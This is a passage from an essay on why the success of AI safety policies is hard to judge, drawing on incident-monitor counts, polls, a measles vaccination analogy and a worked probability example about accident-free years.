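Anyone who wants to claim that safety policy failed can also cite the monitor. By December 5, 2026, it listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, 15 percent more than in mid-September, though it still lists some events twice.

Surveys show that the public is worried about AI, but they show less about what people think of particular safeguards. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 57 percent of US adults rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25 percent rated its benefits as high. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development, but people can support a rule without believing that it has worked. To avoid the limits of Quinnipiac's question, a useful poll on credit would also have to include better models, more careful users and "nobody knows" among the possible answers.

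Views of AI may show a gap like the one between local and national views of crime. Most people have uneventful conversations with chatbots, so they learn about serious harm mainly from the news. If so, public worry will follow news coverage more closely than the incident rate, and a safeguard could work well for years without the public noticing.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Besides claiming too much credit for a policy, people can make the opposite error of concluding, once it has worked, that there was never any danger. Measles shows both errors. Vital City reports that the disease killed about 8,000 Americans a year a century ago and none in 2024, and blames the antivaccination movement for its return in 2025, when three people died. Parents who have never seen measles can easily come to fear the vaccine more than the disease.

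But Vital City also credits vaccination with a plunge in measles deaths in the 1920s, although the vaccine arrived only in 1963. By then, better nutrition and medical care had cut deaths to around 400 or 500 a year. The vaccine then prevented nearly all of the remaining infections. It has received too much credit for the early decline in deaths, and some parents give it too little credit for keeping the disease away.

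A period without accidents is poor evidence about whether a danger was real. Suppose experts warn of a 10 percent chance of a serious AI accident each year, and a new safeguard cuts it to 1 percent. The chance of five years without an accident is then 95 percent, compared with 100 percent if there had never been any danger. Five accident-free years therefore hardly help to distinguish a good safeguard from a false alarm. They are somewhat better evidence against a useless safeguard, since the chance of five such years would be only 59 percent if the danger were real and the safeguard did nothing.

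Incident records can further obscure successful prevention by counting it as trouble. Bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped a romance scam that used AI-generated photographs before the 81-year-old target lost any money, but the OECD's monitor still lists the scam as an incident. Google and Mozilla decided to phase out a widely used encryption standard after a US intelligence agency warned that AI-driven discoveries threatened it, and the monitor lists that decision as a hazard. A later attack on systems that kept the old standard would show that the warning was justified, but without one, some people will call the switch a waste of money, and it will be hard to prove them wrong.
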